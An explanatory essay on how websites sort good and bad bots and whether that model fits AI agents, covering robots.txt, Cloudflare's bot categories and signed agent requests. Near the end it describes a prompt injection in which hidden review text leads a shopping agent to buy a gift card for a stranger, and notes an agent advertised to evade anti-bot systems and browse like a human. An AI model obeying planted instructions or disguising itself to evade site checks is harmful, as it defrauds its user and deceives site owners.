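# Good bots and bad bots as a model for judging AI agents

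## What are good bots and bad bots, and what is an AI agent?

A bot is software that makes requests to websites, or posts on platforms, without a person directing each action. Search engines use bots to find pages, companies use them to check that their sites are working, and thieves use them to guess passwords. Many website owners distinguish good bots, which serve a purpose the owner accepts, identify themselves and follow the site's rules, from bad bots, which attack, defraud or deceive. Bot management is the industry term for the tools and policies used to tell the two apart.

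AI agents began visiting websites in about 2023. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. For example, an agent asked to book a flight opens the airline's site, fills in the form and pays. The agent is a bot, but it acts for a particular person, often one the site owner would be glad to serve. Site owners have some thirty years of practice at sorting bots, which is the obvious model for judging agents, though it is less clear that the model fits.

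Any such visit involves several parties. The site owner runs the website or platform and sets its rules. The developer builds the bot, or the model inside it. The operator runs the bot, and the user is the person it acts for. One party may hold more than one of these roles. Google both develops and operates its search crawler, which acts for no particular user. Someone who installs a free agent program on a laptop and sends it shopping is both operator and user.

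### What one request reveals

When someone follows a link to a shop's product page, the browser sends a request to the shop's server, the computer that holds the page. The request comes from an IP address, a number the server uses to address its reply and which also shows roughly what kind of network the visitor is on, such as home broadband or a data centre. Before any content is sent, the browser and server agree on encryption, and the browser's opening message lists the methods it supports. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) explains that the message's contents vary with the software, so a server can often recognise a program from them whatever name the program gives, which is one form of fingerprinting.

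The visiting program then sends the request itself, which contains the path of the page and some lines of description. One of these lines is the user-agent string, in which the program identifies itself. Scripts on the page can also collect the screen size and installed fonts, and record how the visitor types and moves the mouse. The server logs the time of each request, so the owner can see whether a visitor is requesting one page a minute or fifty a second.

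The owner can't tell from any of this why the visitor came, and even the name is unreliable, because the sender can write anything in the user-agent string. Even an accurate string may tell the owner very little. Radware's *Not All AI Traffic Is Created Equal*, a post by a company that sells bot management, shows a simplified request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent for a shop's checkout page. The user-agent string is that of an ordinary Chrome browser on Linux, because agents usually operate real browsers, which send their usual strings. Only a cryptographic signature, in separate lines, identifies the sender, and Radware says most agent traffic doesn't have one.

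### robots.txt

The oldest way for a site owner to give bots instructions is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a site that states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Each group of lines starts with a bot's name, or an asterisk for every bot, then lists paths. "Disallow: /tmp/" under an asterisk means that all bots should keep out of the tmp folder. Martijn Koster, then at the British company Nexor, devised the scheme after crawlers (bots that travel the web by following links) overwhelmed Koster's site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Koster proposed the idea to other web developers in an email of 25 February, *Important* (1994), and acknowledged there that robots caused operational problems but also provided very useful services. Koster hoped the list would not fall into a "robots are good/bad" discussion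 "that won't be resolved".

By 30 June 1994, most robot authors on a dedicated mailing list had agreed on a text. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists the grievances behind it, including robots that swamped servers with rapid-fire requests, and states that the standard "is not enforced by anybody". A few days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots then running either already used it or had their authors' promise of support. It remained an informal custom until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022). Compliance stayed voluntary. The RFC states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who needs to keep a page private has to protect it another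 way, such as with a password.

RFC 9309 also recommends that a crawler's user-agent string contain its name and describe its purpose. So a crawler that follows the full standard gives its name, states its purpose and stays out of the parts of a site the owner has disallowed.

### Three criteria and four bots

Those are close to the three criteria owners use to judge bots in general. Intent is the operator's purpose in running the bot. Disclosure is whether the bot truthfully declares that it is automated and on whose behalf it acts. Behaviour is what it does on the site. Cloudflare, a company whose network carries and protects the traffic of millions of websites, drew on all three in its draft principles for AI bots. The principles say that a bot should identify itself truthfully, declare a single purpose and respect the owner's stated preferences. One principle is headed "Act with good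 intent", but the text beneath it is about behaviour, specifically that bots should not flood sites.

A search crawler is clearly a good bot. It fetches pages so that people can find them through a search engine, which most site owners want. It identifies itself, and the crawlers of the large search engines generally follow robots.txt. An uptime monitor requests a page every minute or so and alerts somebody when the site doesn't respond. Often the site owner pays for it. Its traffic is plainly automated and site owners don't mind, so looking automated can't be what makes a bot bad.

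A password-guessing bot fails all three criteria. F5's *OWASP Automated Threats to Web Applications*, a guide from another security company, describes attackers who try common combinations of usernames and passwords on a login page until one works. The operator means to break into accounts and has every reason to disguise the bot as an ordinary browser, and the bot causes many failed logins. The three criteria agree on the crawler, the monitor and the password guesser, so an owner who could check only one criterion would mostly still judge these bots correctly.

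A price scraper, which goes through a shop's product pages and copies the prices, is hard to classify as good or bad. OWASP (2015), a non-profit foundation for software security, describes scraping as collecting content or other data "for use elsewhere", and those uses differ. The operator may be a rival shop that wants to undercut every price by a penny, a comparison site that will send buyers, or a statistician measuring inflation. Their bots can send identical requests. Even if a scraper gives its true name, fetches one page every few seconds, breaks into nothing and deceives nobody, the shop may still want it gone.

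Such a bot is unwanted without being malicious, a distinction Fayolle and colleagues also draw. Their malicious bots exploit security flaws, try out stolen passwords, commit fraud, send spam or steal content, while their unwanted bots use up server capacity, increase the bandwidth bill and crowd out human visitors. Because they class "content theft" as malicious, a scraper could fall into either group depending on who describes it. OWASP's *Automated Threats to Web Applications* avoids this problem by leaving out motive and covering automated use that departs from accepted behaviour and has undesirable effects on the site. But in practice, the site owner decides what counts as accepted.

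The owner has its own interests. A shop that blocks price scrapers may be protecting its servers or its sales forecasts. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) warns that bots that query prices continuously can create false signals of demand, which would distort those forecasts. The shop may also be making its prices harder to compare, which helps the shop but not its customers.

Crawlers that gather text for AI companies divide opinion in the same way. Thales (2026), the French technology group that owns Imperva, classes AI crawlers with search engines as harmless traffic, while Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network. According to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, which Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear wrote for Cloudflare, search sends visitors to a site, while AI answers increasingly replace the visit. Cloudflare's reason for blocking these crawlers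 therefore has little to do with how they behave on a page. Google's crawler collects for both search and AI, so a site owner who welcomes one but resents the other can't decide from its name whether to block it.

### How much traffic is automated

TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that bots made 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, based on data retrieved from Cloudflare's public dashboard on 1 October. The bots' share depends on which requests are counted. For web pages alone, Cloudflare put it at 57.5% in June, which *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported as the point where bots overtook people. Counting only pages raises the bots' share because a person's browser also fetches images, scripts and fonts with each page, while many bots fetch only the page.

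Classification adds its own error. The bot share on the dashboard jumped about two points on 24 September, on the same day in several unrelated countries, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it labels as automated. Agents that pass for people are counted as people, which lowers the figure. A count of requests is also not a count of visitors, because one question to a research agent can set off twenty searches, as an engineer points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*. About a third of requests is a reasonable working figure for bots, and agents are the least accurately measured part of it.

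### An agent at the checkout

AI companies run several kinds of bot. Some collect training text, and some fetch a page when a person asks a chatbot about it. Both resemble older crawlers. AI agents instead operate a browser in a loop, which *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes. Software sends the language model the current state of the page, either as the page's underlying structure or as a screenshot. The model picks an action, such as clicking or typing, the browser carries it out, and the model receives the new state and picks again. In the paper's tests, seven agents, including ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. All seven finished every task, typically within three minutes. Many agents send a generic browser's user-agent string, and some run on the user's own machine, so their requests come from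 a home IP address.

Suppose a regular customer of an outdoor shop asks an agent in her own browser to find the best walking boots under £100 and buy them. The agent logs in with her account. The shop receives a known customer's name and correct password from her usual address and an ordinary browser, then requests for thirty product pages in four minutes, and then an order.

A shop would welcome the user's intent but can't observe it, and a thief who had her password could send an agent through the same steps. Nobody has disclosed that an agent is involved, though nobody has lied, since the browser is Chrome and the account is hers. The agent behaves like a price scraper for four minutes and like a customer at the end. The user has permitted all of this, but nobody has asked the shop. Verifying the agent's identity wouldn't settle whether it is a good bot either. Radware notes that a verified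 ChatGPT agent may be buying a product for a user or scraping the entire catalogue, and its signature is valid in both cases.

The bot-management industry has noticed the problem. According to *Bot Management Graduates*, by the market research firm Forrester, the software was once used to answer "bot or not?" and later "good bot, bad bot, or human?". Buyers now also need it to work out the intent of the traffic and how far to trust it. Thales has begun to list AI agents as a third category beside good and bad bots, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. The new category gives the shop a label for the agent, but the shop still has to decide whether to accept the order. Which of the three criteria, intent, disclosure or behaviour, still sorts such a visitor correctly?

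## How do websites sort bots, and how much depends on intent?

Websites usually infer a bot's intent from who sent it and what it does, because a request doesn't show the purpose of the person behind it. This inference is often safe, since hardly anyone has an innocent reason to try a thousand passwords on a stranger's account. It becomes less reliable the more the bot behaves like a customer or a customer's agent.

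### A hundred websites with no visitors

Testing how well a site sorts its visitors requires a set of correctly labelled visits, but labelling them requires a sorting method that already works. Li, Amin Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, avoided this circularity by building websites that no person had any reason to visit. They set up 100 of these "honeysites" around the world, each running one of five common web programs, such as WordPress. They used domain names that had never existed before and didn't advertise the sites or submit them to search engines. Every visitor therefore had to be a bot or, occasionally, a bot's operator following up on what the bot had found.

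Between 24 January and 24 August 2020, the sites received 26.4 million requests from 287,017 IP addresses. The researchers labelled 1.3% of the requests benign and 57% malicious, and couldn't classify the other 42%. The 57% isn't an estimate for the web as a whole, because the honeysites had no goods to hoard or prices to copy, and few search crawlers had found them, so their mix of bots was unlike a real shop's. The data also predate AI agents. The 42% is more informative, because the researchers couldn't classify those requests even in close to ideal conditions, with no human traffic to separate out.

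The paper defines benign bots as those that ask for valid pages much as a browser would, "with no apparent intent to attack". In practice, the benign label depended largely on identity. The group consisted of search engines and scanners belonging to known companies and institutions, such as the Internet Archive. To check a visitor's name, the researchers used reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name registered for an IP address. An address that belongs to Google should lead back to one of Google's domains. Of 317,820 requests made in the names of four search engines, 92.3% passed the check. For the Chinese search engine Baidu, only 61 of 2,284 did. Li and colleagues inferred intent from false names. They took the false Googlebots to be malicious actors who used Google's name to avoid being blocked.

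One bot downloaded only JavaScript files, the scripts that run in a visitor's browser, and never ran them. Its IP address belonged to a Chinese antivirus company, so the researchers suspected that it was collecting scripts to study malicious software. They would have had little reason to suspect this if the same downloads had come from an anonymous home connection.

### When a request can only be an attack

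Li and colleagues counted a bot as malicious if it submitted unsolicited data, typically a username and password on a login page, or requested something that had never existed on the site. For example, some bots requested the WordPress login page from sites that ran a different program, Drupal. Others requested files that certain flawed programs leave on a server and that an attacker can use to run commands.

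The rule works because the researchers had removed the innocent explanations. Nobody had an account on a honeysite, so nobody could be a customer who had forgotten a password. The domains were new, so no old link or bookmark could lead to a page that no longer existed. The researchers could therefore treat the request itself as proof of bad intent, at least for practical purposes.

On a working shop's website, suspicious requests can have innocent explanations. Customers mistype passwords, and old links lead to missing pages. A security tester hired by the owner requests the same vulnerable files as an attacker. An agent may submit a login form because its user told it to, or request a page that doesn't exist because its language model guessed the address. The shop can still treat such requests as evidence, but it needs more of them to be confident, and the bots in the study rarely sent many.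 Of those that tried to log in, 99.6% made fewer than ten attempts on a site before moving to another, so on a site with real customers, many would look like people who had forgotten their passwords.

Even on the honeysites, the rule could be wrong about a bot's intent. A researcher might scan the web for a newly announced flaw to warn the owners of affected sites. The scan would request files that a honeysite doesn't have, so the rule would class it as malicious. Timing wouldn't distinguish the researcher from an attacker, since both would want to start soon after the announcement. In the study, the first attempts to exploit one flaw in Netgear devices arrived on the day the method became public.

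The undecided requests mostly came from bots that did too little to reveal a purpose. Half of all IP addresses sent only one request. Li and colleagues guess that these bots were filling databases for later use, or looking for something the honeysites didn't have. They also traced 114,489 requests to four scanners that survey large parts of the internet. They knew which tools had sent those requests and what they had requested, but still found the intention unclear because the same data can serve harmless and malicious purposes. For example, a thief, a statistician and a company selling upgrades could all use a survey of which sites run an outdated program.

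### What a false name proves

The study also measured how often bots gave a false identity by comparing each visitor's user-agent string with the fingerprint of its opening encryption message. Of 30,233 clients that claimed to be Chrome or Firefox, most were simple command-line tools or programs built on basic Go and Python libraries. The paper reports the share of false claims as 86.2%, but its own counts (27,860 out of 30,233) give about 92%.

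Li and colleagues point out that researchers and security companies also disguise their bots, so a false name doesn't prove malice, although a busy site owner may be sensible to assume it. An operator might change a bot's name to find out whether a site shows different pages to different visitors, which isn't possible under a name the site recognises. A false name is therefore evidence that the operator wants to avoid special treatment, but we can still only guess why.

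This kind of lie was easy to detect in 2020 because the bots' tools were crude. About 99.3% of the bots couldn't run JavaScript, which every ordinary browser can. An agent that operates a real copy of Chrome has a real Chrome fingerprint, so websites need other signs to detect it, such as how it types and scrolls.

### A list of twenty-one threats

The honeysite rule covers requests that have no proper use on the site. The best-known list of bad bot activity, by contrast, mostly covers bots that use a site's ordinary functions in ways the owner doesn't want. OWASP's volunteers compiled it from research papers, news reports and accounts of real attacks. OWASP's *Category:Automated Threat* lists all 21 entries, beginning with Carding (OAT-001), in which bots use the checkout page as its designers intended but make many small payments to learn which stolen card numbers still work.

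The entries use different criteria to define bot activity. Skewing, which means repeated clicks or page requests "intended to alter some metric", depends on the operator's purpose. The entry for solving the puzzles meant to keep bots out names only an act, as does the entry for Sniping, the last-minute auction bid that people often make by hand. Another entry, for bots that tie up a shop's stock without ever completing a purchase, is based mainly on the harm to the owner. Scalping means obtaining scarce goods, such as concert tickets, "by unfair methods", so someone has to decide what is fair.

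OWASP explicitly considers intent when it discusses denial of service, the flooding of a site until it stops working. Site owners often report such an attack when a bot was doing something else too aggressively and the outage was "a side-effect instead of the primary intent". The distinction is useful to engineers, who would fix the two problems differently, but the server fails in the same way in both cases. OWASP's glossary also doesn't require intent in its definition of a threat, which covers errors, failures and acts of God as well as malicious people.

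Two entries come close to describing an AI agent. One is an intermediary application that gathers a person's accounts and acts on their behalf, as some budgeting services do with bank accounts. The other is Expediting, which OWASP's *Automation project briefing* (2015) defines as performing actions to speed up slow or tedious tasks "on behalf of a person". Doing this in an online game is cheating, because the tedium is part of the game, but it is also why somebody would ask an agent to fill in a long insurance form.

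OWASP wrote the list so that website owners, suppliers and security teams would use terms the same way, for example in a contract that requires protection against Carding. It can help owners decide what to guard against, but an owner who used it to decide which visitors were bad would turn away a customer's agent because it saves the customer time.

### How a bot becomes verified

Bot-management companies have to use such distinctions to decide how to handle each request. One shortcut is to keep a directory of known bots so that they don't have to classify those bots from scratch. Cloudflare calls the bots it has checked "verified bots", and it has changed its rules for admitting them.

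An earlier set of rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, explicitly required a bot's purpose to be "benign or helpful" to both the site owner and the service's users. The policy explained this requirement by listing forbidden activities, including scraping, scalping and trying out stolen passwords, so in effect a bot's purpose was good if it avoided such conduct. The policy also set measurable limits, such as one request per second.

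Cloudflare's current rules, in *Verified bots*, set two conditions, neither of which requires a benign purpose. The operator must identify the bot honestly, in a way that Cloudflare can check, using a cryptographic signature, a published list of IP addresses and a stable user-agent string, or reverse DNS. The bot must also avoid abuse, which means obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable request rate, and having no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

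Cloudflare's grounds for removing a bot include traffic that doesn't match its disclosed purpose. An operator who declares an uptime monitor and then uses it to copy an entire catalogue has broken the rules, even if the copy is for a charity. Someone running a price scraper can stay within them by declaring it openly and following robots.txt. Cloudflare therefore compares the declared purpose with the bot's observable behaviour, without judging whether the purpose is good.

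Other breaches don't depend on the operator's intent. A service can lose its status because an attacker has taken over its IP addresses or because it has left security flaws unpatched, even if the operator was a victim or merely careless. This is reasonable from the site owner's side, since a hijacked crawler is dangerous whatever its operator intended.

According to Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Cloudflare therefore keeps testing verified bots after admission, checking whether they follow robots.txt and obey server responses telling them to slow down.

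### Why "verified" stopped meaning "allowed"

Until July 2026, Cloudflare let verified bots through by default. Lee and Becker announced the end of this policy that month in Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default, but a verified bot now gets in only if the site owner allows its category.

The old rule combined the question of whether a bot is honest with the question of whether a site wants it. Verification can show that a crawler belongs to a particular AI company and behaves politely, but a newspaper may still not want its articles in that company's next model. Site owners do distinguish between honest bots. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search.

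Lee and Becker replaced the question of whether a bot is "AI" with questions about what it does on a site, what it stores and how it reuses what it stores. Cloudflare now sorts known bots into eleven classes, and a bot can belong to several. Three have simple controls that every customer can use:

- Search covers crawlers that build an index of pages in order to answer questions later.
- Agent covers software that visits a page on a person's behalf, usually while the person waits.
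- Training covers crawlers that collect text to train or adjust a model.

Among the other classes, Transact covers checkouts on a user's behalf, Data Collection covers price scraping, and Security Testing covers vulnerability scans. Most of the rest cover services such as uptime monitors, advertising checks, link previews and feed readers. The agent that bought walking boots would count as Agent while it compared products and as Transact when it paid, if Cloudflare recognised it.

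Cloudflare calls these classes behaviours, which is accurate for some of them. A site owner could tell an uptime monitor from a crawler by reading the server's log. But the owner can't tell Search from Training this way, because both involve fetching a page and the difference arises later, on the operator's own computers. Another label records whether the operator keeps nothing, stores excerpts with a link, or reproduces whole pages. Cloudflare denies verified status to bots that reproduce whole pages, yet an owner can't identify them from the log either.

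Cloudflare bases these labels partly on what operators declare about how their bots use content, through a dashboard introduced in *BotBase for Operators* (2026). It can change a label if a bot's public documentation or observed behaviour contradicts it. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, its blocks also cover some unverified bots that appear to belong to the same class, so Cloudflare may label a bot by its behaviour even if the operator has declared nothing.

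Knowing that a bot belongs to the Security Testing class isn't enough to judge it, because a scan by a tester the site's owner hired and a scan by an attacker are the same activity. The tester has the owner's permission, but that can't be determined from the scan. The Transact class has the same limitation, since paying with a stolen card is also a checkout.

Cloudflare also labels bots by who controls them. A bot is direct if a single operator controls it, and an intermediary if many people can give it tasks. Google's crawler is direct, so a site owner who knows that Google sent it can reasonably guess why. A hosted agent service is an intermediary, and Cloudflare warns that a site owner may trust the company that runs such a service without trusting everyone who uses it. A bot's identity was the best evidence sites had of its purpose, but an agent's identity often shows only which company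 runs it, not which user is directing it.

### Crawlers with more than one purpose

Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot all collect pages both for search and for training AI models. The programmer Simon Willison has called this "deeply unfair", because a site can't refuse training without also leaving the search results, and because rival model makers can't put sites under the same pressure.

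Lee and Becker's answer in July was to apply the strictest rule that fitted any of a crawler's purposes. From 15 September, a site that blocked Training would also have blocked Googlebot, and would eventually have disappeared from Google's search results. Cloudflare hoped that this would push companies to run separate crawlers, but it would also have penalised site owners for Google's decision to use one crawler for both search and training.

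Cloudflare retreated before the date arrived. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, offered mixed crawlers a way to stay. Their operators had to meet four requirements:

- honour a request in robots.txt not to train on a site's pages
- let sites opt out of AI summaries
- show owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on how search used them
- demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't lower a site's place in ordinary search results

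In the same post, Cloudflare dropped the default blocks it had planned for new domains, which would have covered training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. New customers now start with no blocks unless they say they earn money from advertisements, in which case Cloudflare sets Training to "Disallow".

The final version, from September, gives site owners four settings for Training. "Allow" admits every training crawler. "Disallow AI Training" adds a rule against training to robots.txt, blocks crawlers that only train, and admits mixed crawlers that Cloudflare has designated "Accountable". "Block" excludes both training-only and mixed crawlers from the whole site, which means giving up Google search. A fourth setting blocks the same crawlers only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the scheme as a model shared with Apple, Google and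 Microsoft. Google and Apple already comply when sites disallow training, as Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, while Microsoft's support for the robots.txt rule isn't due until early 2027.

Rijo points out that Googlebot still fetches the page, so site owners have to trust Google to keep its word about not training on it. Separate crawlers would make the purpose of each visit clearer, but owners would still have to trust the company, since it could also train on pages its search crawler had collected. Lee's requirements give owners something to check, though much of the evidence would come from the operators.

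### Who sets the categories

Cloudflare sells bot management, so it has an interest in customers wanting finer control over bots. It also decides what the categories are, which bots go in them and which operators count as accountable. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reports that the company announced a tool that lets sites charge visitors for access alongside the July controls, and its developer platform runs automated services for thousands of operators. None of this makes the categories wrong. Most owners couldn't identify hundreds of crawlers by themselves, and a published directory is easier to criticise than a private blocklist.

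The worry is more about Cloudflare's scale. Lee and Becker put its share at more than 20% of web domains and call the loss of trusted status across them "a deterrent with teeth". In 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* objected to an earlier one-click block, arguing that the company was becoming a central arbiter of what information flows on the internet. It preferred open standards developed by a wider community, in the tradition of robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore such standards, which is much of the reason site owners turned to Cloudflare. Owners who dislike Cloudflare's categories can still write their own rules. Bot operators can edit what they have declared, but Cloudflare reserves the right to reassign the category.

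## What does it prove when an agent says who it is?

To apply a rule to one company's bots, a site owner has to know which visitors belong to that company. A visitor's name, its IP address and the domain name registered for that address all offer some evidence. A cryptographic signature offers better evidence, and several large companies have begun to send one. But even a valid signature shows at most which company's service sent a request, not who was using the service or what that person wanted.

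### Names and addresses

The user-agent string is the weakest evidence, because any program can copy Google's. It is also awkward for an honest agent to use, because it may have to name both the agent and its browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent may be running Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and need sites to treat it as Chromium so that their pages display properly.

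An operator can also publish a list of the IP addresses its bot uses. This is harder to fake, because a server replies to the address a request came from, so an impostor using someone else's address wouldn't receive the page. But many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies. The cloud company publishes the addresses as its own, the operator publishes them again, and, as Meunier and Major note, little ties the operator's list to the business renting the machines. Addresses also pass from one customer to another. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, a list of permitted addresses is out of date a week after it is written. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

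Li and colleagues used reverse DNS to expose false Googlebots. Reverse DNS alone can't prove that a crawler is Google's, because whoever controls a block of addresses can assign any domain name to those addresses, including one of Google's. A careful site also looks up the name and checks that it leads back to the same address, which only Google can arrange for a Google domain. The check is good evidence about a crawler that doesn't share its machines, but if one machine runs agents for a thousand customers, they all share its address and it can't distinguish them.

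An agent could instead agree on a password with each site it visits. Meunier and Major reject this as impractical for any agent that deals with more than a few sites, and as risky, because each additional site that holds the password could leak it.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets a bot prove its identity to a site it has never dealt with. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the current draft, dated September 2026. The standard relies on a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The bot's operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature, a string of characters that depends on both the key and the text being signed. Anyone with the public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce a new one.

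Suppose the customer who wanted walking boots had used an agent hosted by a company at agent.example, instead of one in her own browser. The company has already put its public key in a file at a fixed path on its website. When the agent asks the shop for a page, its request looks something like this, in simplified form:

```
GET /walking-boots
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
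Signature-Input: covers Host and Signature-Agent;
                 created 10:00:00; expires 10:01:00;
                 key ID ba3e64; tag web-bot-auth
Signature: abc123
```

The first two lines make up an ordinary request. The shop uses Signature-Agent to find the public key. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the period when it is valid, and the key that made it. The tag marks the signature as belonging to Web Bot Auth, since programs also sign web requests for other reasons. The last line is the signature.

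The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, then makes the following checks:

1. It downloads the file of public keys from agent.example, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It picks out the key with the matching ID. Software computes the ID from the key itself, so an operator can't give one key another's ID.
3. It reassembles the signed text from the request it received. Here that means the shop's domain name, the Signature-Agent line and the details in Signature-Input.
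4. It uses the public key to test the signature against that text, and confirms that the signature hasn't expired.

If somebody had changed the Signature-Agent line to name another company, or sent the same request to another shop, the text in step 3 would be different and the test would fail. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish a failed test from one they couldn't complete. For example, the file at agent.example might be offline, which isn't evidence of forgery.

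The signature in the example covers the shop's domain name but not the page. Until 10:01, anyone who obtained a copy, perhaps from a server's logs, could attach it to a different request to the same shop, even one that places an order. An agent can prevent this by also signing the path and the type of request. When submitting a form, it can also sign a digest, a short code computed from the form's contents. All of this is optional in the draft, so a shop that takes orders from agents needs to check what a signature covers as well as whether it is valid.

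Giving signatures a short lifetime also limits the damage. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo, because it doesn't check whether a signature has already been used. A stolen key is a harder problem because the draft has no way to cancel it. The operator can delete the key from its file, but each site will accept the key until it next downloads the file. Sites may keep their copy of the draft's sample file for a day.

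### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at agent.example signed the request. Meunier and Major add that it doesn't identify the person or company running the agent, or show that the agent is harmless or that anyone has authorised the request. The site still has to connect the web address to a company. That is easy for a well-known domain, and Cloudflare requires operators to register their key files before it counts their traffic as verified. But a fraudster can buy a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

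The protocol isn't designed to stop this, only to make honest operators recognisable from one visit to the next. A shop that has had no trouble from agent.example for a year can take that record into account when the same address turns up again, even if the shop has never found out who owns it.

A careless site can also credit a request to the wrong party. Suppose the fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and the shop stores it. The fraudster then signs a request with that key but names agent.example in it. If the shop looks up keys by ID alone, it will find the stored key, confirm the signature and blame agent.example for whatever follows. The company at agent.example couldn't detect this, because the shop never asked for the company's file. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the key and the web address as a pair.

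Even when the shop knows exactly which company it is dealing with, it doesn't know the user or the task. An agent could state its purpose in an extra line and sign that too, an option Meunier and Major mention. The shop would then have proof of who made the statement, but it would have no more reason than before to think the statement true. The working group responsible for the draft isn't going to settle the matter either. Its charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes identifying users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intents and keeping track of their reputations. (The IETF is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which also published the robots.txt standard.)

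The shop also can't tell whether the agent is still doing what its user asked. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. If hidden text in a product review led the boots agent to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger, the company's software would sign that request just as it had signed the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reports documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities in two of the five browser agents it covers.

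### Trusting a service without trusting its users

A signature is most informative for a bot that Cloudflare labels "direct", such as a search engine's own crawler. If the signature is valid, the company that signed the request also decided to send it.

With an intermediary, such as a hosted agent service, someone other than the operator made that decision. In Cloudflare's example, a person types a question into one company's app, the app passes the question to another company's AI assistant, and the assistant fetches a page. The site can identify the assistant's operator, but not the person or the company behind the app. Cloudflare's own directory lists its Browser Run product, which operates browsers for customers' programs and AI agents, as an intermediary.

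In Lee and Becker's example, a site owner might trust the payments company Stripe without trusting everybody who has "wired Stripe's tools into a weekend project". Blocking an intermediary because of one abusive user cuts off all its honest users, but allowing it lets the abusive user in too.

The intermediary's business customers could partly solve this problem by signing their own requests. According to Cloudflare, Amazon wants to make this possible on Bedrock AgentCore, its platform where companies build and run agents, so that sites see individual agents rather than AgentCore "as a monolith". In September 2026 AgentCore was still signing with its own key, but Rijo reported that customers' keys were planned. Separate keys would let a theatre admit a travel company's agent and refuse a ticket tout's, though Cloudflare acknowledges that they wouldn't identify the travel company's own customers.

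Cloudflare is also experimenting with having the intermediary name the party responsible for a request. The experiment uses an existing line called Forwarded, which lets an intermediary pass on details that would otherwise be lost. In Lee and Becker's example the line reads `Forwarded: for="openai"`, and the intermediary can add how the named party will use the content. An owner who has decided to allow OpenAI would then allow its requests whether they arrived directly or through several trusted intermediaries.

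The example names a company, although Cloudflare describes the experiment as forwarding information about the end user. A company's name helps if the company is a small developer using a large platform, but much less if it has millions of users of its own. The intermediary writes the line, so the site would also be relying on it to tell the truth about its customers. A signature could show that nobody had altered the name on the way, but a dishonest intermediary could sign a false name.

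Naming individual users would narrow the problem further but reduce their privacy. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a company or a role. Lee and Becker doubt that their own scheme will extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable".

A more recent proposal is meant to let sites distinguish between an agent's users without naming them. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets a site act on one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from data in a way that is hard to reverse. In principle, a shop could block the code of an account that had caused trouble without learning whose account it was. The shop would still know nothing about the purpose of an account it hadn't seen before, and a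 blocked user might open another one.

In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses a browser hosted by another company, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. Valid signatures show the site that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone what Alice had permitted. Loosemore's briefing for public services and businesses, *Know Your Agent* (2026), therefore treats "Who sent this?" and "What did the person allow?" as separate checks, and the second needs a different kind of proof.

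### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

The AI Agent Index gives the best overall picture of how agents identified themselves before signing began to spread. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 prominent agents and recorded what their developers had documented by 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers worked from public information and didn't test how the agents behaved on websites. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the information, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

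For 21 of the 30 agents, no documented practice was found of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. This doesn't mean the other nine always disclosed it. The figure covers disclosure to people as well as to websites, and the business platforms generally left it to the companies deploying their agents to inform people.

Seven of the 30 agents published both a stable user-agent string and the address ranges a site would need to check it. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and sent requests from home or local addresses, so their requests looked like a person's. Only one, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests.

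Some of the six may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since an agent running in its user's own browser looks like this by default. Browser Use, however, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". A site receiving requests from both kinds of agent might be unable to tell them apart.

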